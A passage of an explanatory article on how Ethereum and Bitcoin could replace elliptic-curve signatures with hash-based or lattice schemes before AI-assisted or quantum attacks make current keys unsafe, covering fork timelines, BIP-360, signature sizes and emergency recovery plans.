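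Binance reduced the risk in December by publishing the addresses in advance and moving the coins in batches. Rivas also found test amounts among the balances. For someone with modest savings and no such procedures, a mistake is probably more likely than a thief spending a week of GPU time on their key.

### Is it enough for coins to sit still?

Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly objected that moving coins to fresh addresses protects them only until they are moved again. He also proposed a backup based on hash functions that networks could switch on if ECDSA fell, which suggests he thought this was possible. He could therefore consider bunker mode inadequate and still take Drake's warning seriously.

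Whether he is right depends on the speed of the attack. If it takes minutes, he is right, and owners would still have their coins but be afraid to spend them. An attack that took a week per key at first might soon get faster, because thieves could add hardware and researchers could improve the method.

Drake accepts that bunker mode is temporary. He wrote in the October post that leaving it safely "will require post-AI cryptography". Binance concedes in its notice that full protection against quantum computers requires Bitcoin itself to adopt new signatures.

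## How quickly can blockchains replace elliptic curves?

Ethereum's developers aim to finish replacing elliptic curves between mid-2028 and the end of 2029, depending on which of two targets holds. Bitcoin has no target date, and its users have not agreed on a new signature scheme. If a practical attack arrived within months, as in Drake's worst case, neither network would be ready.

### Where does Ethereum use curves?

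Ethereum relies on elliptic curves in four places. EconoTimes reports that a proposed upgrade called PQAI would replace all four with methods built only on hash functions.

| Part of Ethereum | What it does | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signatures | Authorise users' payments | leanSPHINCS, a hash-based signature |
| BLS signatures | Let validators vote on blocks and combine the votes | leanXMSS, another hash-based signature |
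| KZG commitments | Give a short fingerprint of a large batch of data, so that nodes can check small samples of it | Sampling that uses hashes |
| SNARKs on curves such as BN254 | Prove that someone did a calculation correctly | Hash-only proofs from a program called leanVM |

KZG commitments have an unusual weakness because they all depend on one secret number. Participants in a public ceremony created the number jointly, and each deleted their own share. The ceremony's published output includes G multiplied by that number. Anyone who recovered the number by solving this one discrete logarithm problem could prove false claims about any data the commitments cover.

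Upgrading a blockchain will not repair every application that runs on it. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that on 6 December the foundation urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, an application that hides who paid whom. The foundation said today's computers could attack a cryptographic system that such privacy applications use, but the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. Tornado Cash's proofs use BN254, but the weakness might be in another algebraic part of the application. Nobody can update the programs that hold its main pools of deposits, so users can protect their money only by withdrawing it.

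### How can a hash function sign a payment?

Leslie Lamport described the simplest hash-based signature in 1979. To sign a single yes or no, the signer first picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. The signer later reveals the first secret for yes or the second for no. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare the result with the published hash, while a forger would have to reverse the hash function.

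Signing the 256-bit hash of a payment takes 256 pairs of secrets, and the signature reveals one secret from each pair. At 32 bytes per secret, the signature is 8,192 bytes long, compared with 64 for ECDSA. The signer can use the key only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets, and a forger could combine secrets from both signatures to sign a different payment.

A refinement shrinks the signature by hashing each secret up to 15 times in a row and publishing the end of the chain. The signer reveals one value from each chain, and its position represents four bits instead of one. A forger could move forward along a chain by hashing, so the signer adds three chains containing a checksum, and the forger would have to move backwards along at least one of them. The signature now needs 67 values, or 2,144 bytes.

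To sign more than once, the signer makes many one-time keys and hashes them together in pairs until a single hash remains, which becomes the public key. Each signature includes the hashes that link its one-time key to the public key. XMSS works like this, and its users must never use the same one-time key twice. Validators can avoid reuse because they vote on a fixed schedule, which can determine the key for each vote. Someone with the same wallet on two phones could easily reuse a key by mistake. SPHINCS, the basis for the planned user signatures, has such a large supply of keys that the signer can safely pick one at random.

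Hash-based signatures also lack the algebra that lets BLS merge thousands of votes into one short signature. If 800,000 validators each vote once every six and a half minutes, about 25,000 vote in each 12-second slot. At 3,000 bytes per vote, that comes to 75 megabytes per slot. leanVM is supposed to solve this by producing one short proof that all the signatures are valid.

Developers want to do the same for payments. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan* (2026), a draft proposal would have nodes combine the signature checks for many transactions into one proof per block. On 17 November the draft still listed its reference implementation, the working code that other programmers follow, as "TBD".

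### Lattices or hashes?

Lattice-based signatures are the main alternative to hash-based ones. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* notes that NIST finalised standards for both in August 2024, ML-DSA for lattices and SLH-DSA (a version of SPHINCS) for hashes. The sizes below come from those standards. The "s" version of SLH-DSA makes smaller signatures, and the "f" version generates signatures faster.

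| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on secp256k1 | Elliptic curve | 33 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | Lattices | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hashes | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128f | Hashes | 32 bytes | 17,088 bytes |

These differences would sharply reduce the number of payments that fit in a Bitcoin block. A block now has room for about 7,100 simple payments that each spend one received amount. If the network kept its size limit and counted the new signatures as it counts today's, a block would hold about 950 of these payments with the lattice-based ML-DSA-44, or about 480 with the hash-based SLH-DSA-128s.

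The argument for hashes is that AI seems less likely to break them. Vitalik Buterin expects AI to weaken the concrete security of lattices within two years. Concrete security is the number of steps an attack takes at the key sizes people use. The attack on HAWK reduced this number for one lattice scheme, but Anthropic's later quantum attack on structured lattices did not reduce it for the standards. Drake still thinks the quantum attack could damage confidence in the standards, because researchers have often reduced the constants that make a new attack impractical. EconoTimes reports that he thinks NIST might have chosen different schemes if the result had come out earlier.

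The Ethereum Foundation's researchers compared five hash functions and on 24 November recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses for addresses. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that the researchers wanted the largest public record of attempted attacks and a wide safety margin. They turned down BLAKE3, a faster function, because fewer people had studied it and it has only seven rounds, compared with Keccak's 24.

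The drawback is slower proofs. leanVM can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the hardware the researchers had in mind. Checking one SLH-DSA-128s signature takes roughly 2,000 hashes, so leanVM could prove about 250 signature checks a second if each hash takes one operation. Ethereum processes a few dozen transactions a second, so the speed looks adequate for payments of that kind.

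Yehuda Lindell points out that hash functions have been broken more often than curves, which is a concern for this plan too because one function would protect everything. But most of those breaks were collisions, and SLH-DSA is designed to stay secure even if someone finds collisions in its hash function. For a network that can handle the extra data, hashes look like the safer choice.

### When would Ethereum finish?

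Ethereum changes its rules through hard forks, upgrades that every node has to install. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) set out a sequence of six forks, starting with Glamsterdam in December 2026. Hegotá comes next, followed by four with only provisional names, I* to L*. The plan was to make payments, validators' votes and data storage quantum-resistant by December 2029, on the assumption that Q-Day could come as early as 2030.

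EconoTimes reported on 1 December that, according to Drake, the foundation had moved its target from 2029 to mid-2028. Danga's article of 25 November still gave 2029, so the change was either very recent or not yet public. Under the September plan, the deadline is also non-negotiable until at least January 2027, when outside experts will help reassess it. The 2029 date is therefore confirmed, but the mid-2028 date rests on EconoTimes' account of Drake's remarks, as does the information about the team that studies attacks on curves with undisclosed AI models.

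The table shows how often Ethereum would have to complete a fork to meet each date, counting from December 2026 and using June for mid-2028.

| Milestone in the September plan | Forks after Glamsterdam | Pace for December 2029 | Pace for June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I*: validators can register new keys | 2 | 18 months | 9 months |
| J*: minimum protection | 3 | 12 months | 6 months |
| K*: full protection, if developers reorder the forks | 4 | 9 months | 4.5 months |
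| L*: full protection in the current order | 5 | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |

Ethereum's last two upgrades, in May and December 2025, were seven months apart, and the Ethereum Foundation scheduled the next, Glamsterdam, a year after that. The foundation calls a pace of one upgrade every 7.2 months "quite aggressive". It is hard to believe that software protecting so much money could be upgraded twice as fast, every 3.6 months.

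EconoTimes' report of 2 December suggests how Ethereum might meet a mid-2028 date. It says Ethereum is now aiming for the I* fork but could move the work to the earlier Hegotá fork. Reaching I* by June 2028 would require one fork every nine months, which is a comfortable pace, but developers would have to fit most of what they had planned for five forks into two.

They could also accept a partial replacement. Under the September plan, J* would include hash-based payments and data sampling, but validators would have only a basic post-quantum "heartbeat" instead of full votes. The foundation describes this as a temporary safeguard that would keep Ethereum running through Q-Day with reduced guarantees. Researchers are still working out what users would lose.

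*Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, which Drake co-wrote with Coratger, Wambsgans and colleagues, proposes that validators register new keys in one fork and start signing with them several forks later. Registering early matters because a validator uses its old key to prove its identity when it registers the new one. Once elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, a thief could register a key in the validator's name.

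Replacing elliptic curves in user accounts depends on the Hegotá upgrade, which is due to introduce "frame transactions". These let an account set its own rules for checking signatures, so the network will not need a hard fork for each new scheme. A new key does not protect an account while the old one still works, so the foundation also wants a rule, EIP-8151, that stops an account from accepting its old secp256k1 key once it has switched to its own rules.

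Even after all the forks, people would still have to act. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team (2026) says migration is hard partly because there are hundreds of millions of accounts, changes could introduce new bugs, and the work requires coordination. Drake wants each part formally verified, with a computer-checked proof that the code meets its specification. This should reduce the risk of replacing a theoretical weakness with a real bug, but it adds work to a crowded schedule.

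### What would BIP-360 change on Bitcoin?

The most developed proposal for Bitcoin, Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 360 (BIP-360), adds a type of address called Pay-to-Merkle-Root, which works like Taproot without the exposed public key. The proposal does not introduce new signatures.

The owner of coins at a Taproot address can spend them either by signing for the public key written in the ledger or by revealing one of several scripts that the address commits to. BIP-360 removes the first option, so the ledger contains only a hash of the scripts. As in bunker mode, the coins would be protected until the owner spent them, which would reveal a script that still contains an ordinary public key.

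The benefit would come if Bitcoin later adopted a post-quantum signature. An owner could then commit to two scripts, one for ordinary signatures and one for the new kind, and choose between them when spending. An early version of BIP-360 also specified new signature schemes, but a later version left them for separate proposals.

BIP-360 is a draft that Bitcoin's editors added to the official collection of proposals in February 2026. That makes it a formal subject of discussion but does not mean anyone has agreed to adopt it. Bitcoin has no foundation that can set a date for adoption. Developers have to write the software, and miners, exchanges, wallet makers and thousands of people who run nodes each decide whether to use it.

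Taproot, which attracted little opposition, took 22 months from its formal draft in January 2020 to activation in November 2021. At the same speed, BIP-360 would take effect in December 2027, well within the period in which Drake says an attack could come. Adding new signatures would require another round of agreement. Moving the coins would then take months. *Downtime Required for Bitcoin Quantum-Safety* (Pont, Kearney and colleagues, 2024) estimates at least 76 days if the network processed nothing else.

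The hardest question is what to do about coins that nobody moves. In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake*, Drake put these at about 10% of all bitcoin. Bitcoin's users can either make them permanently unspendable or leave them for whoever breaks the keys first. Making them unspendable would stop thieves from selling them, but it would break a promise that the network never confiscates property.

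Drake thought the market might decide. If the network split, holders would own coins on both versions and could sell those on the version they disliked. Michael Saylor, whose company holds a few per cent of all bitcoin, favours destroying the coins, and Drake thought Saylor might be able to determine the result alone. Drake also suggested a cut-off, which could cover any coin that has not moved since a particular "halving", a scheduled cut in miners' rewards. Such a rule would have covered the 15,400 bitcoin that an early miner recently moved after nearly 17 years.

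### An emergency backup

Haseeb Qureshi's "cryptographic recovery mode" could protect people if elliptic curves were broken before blockchains finished upgrading. Each account would have a hash-based backup key alongside its ordinary one. Owners would keep using ECDSA to avoid the larger hash-based signatures, and the network would switch to the backup keys only if ECDSA were broken.

The network would have to install the new rules in advance, and owners would have to register their backup keys while an ECDSA signature still proved who they were. Users would also have to agree on what triggers the switch. A false alarm could halt payments for no reason, and switching too late would let thieves empty accounts.

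An automatic trigger could help. Developers could create a curve point by hashing some public text, so that nobody knows its private key, and program the network to switch away from elliptic curves if anyone produced a valid signature for that point. But a thief who could produce the signature would have good reason not to, so the trigger would work only if an honest researcher produced it first or a reward was worth more than the theft.

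Recovery mode cannot return coins stolen before the switch, and it does not help owners who lost their keys or never registered a backup. In *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (2024), Buterin described a way to rescue some owners without a registered backup. Most modern wallets calculate their private keys by hashing a secret seed, which the owner usually writes down as 12 or 24 words. A thief who breaks ECDSA learns the private key but not the seed, so the owner could prove ownership by using a hash-based proof to show that she knows the seed without revealing it. His plan would also undo blocks added after the thefts began. The seed proof would not work for keys that came straight from a random number generator, as in Bitcoin's early software, so it would not save Satoshi's coins.

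### The nine-month window

Drake hopes that a company with a break would prove it without revealing the method. If the attack were practical to run, outsiders could choose a fresh curve point by hashing, say, that morning's headlines, and the company could publish the private key for that point. Anyone could check the key with one multiplication, and it would not reveal how the company found it. If the attack took too much computation to run, the company could publish a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum work.

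How much time this gives depends on how soon others catch up. Drake estimates that open-weight models trail unreleased ones by about nine months. The table applies that lag to four possible dates for the discovery of a practical attack.

| Unreleased model finds the attack | Open-weight models catch up | Gap before June 2028 | Gap before December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | July 2027 | 11 months | 29 months |
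| April 2027 | January 2028 | 5 months | 23 months |
| September 2027 | June 2028 | None | 18 months |
| March 2029 | December 2029 | None | None |

Anthropic reportedly found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October 2026, though nobody has said publicly that it is practical against wallets. For Ethereum to replace elliptic curves in time, the discovery would have to come no earlier than September 2027 under the reported target, or March 2029 under the confirmed one.

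The nine months also start at the discovery, so if a company waits three months to announce it, only six remain. Nine months is an average gap in general ability, and the gap could be shorter for this attack because a public warning would tell other researchers where to look. A government with its own advanced models would not have to wait for open-weight ones. But thieves would still need computers to run the attack, and the first thieves might break only a few keys a month. Owners with unexposed keys could stay in bunker mode for much of the gap, but Ethereum's validators could not.
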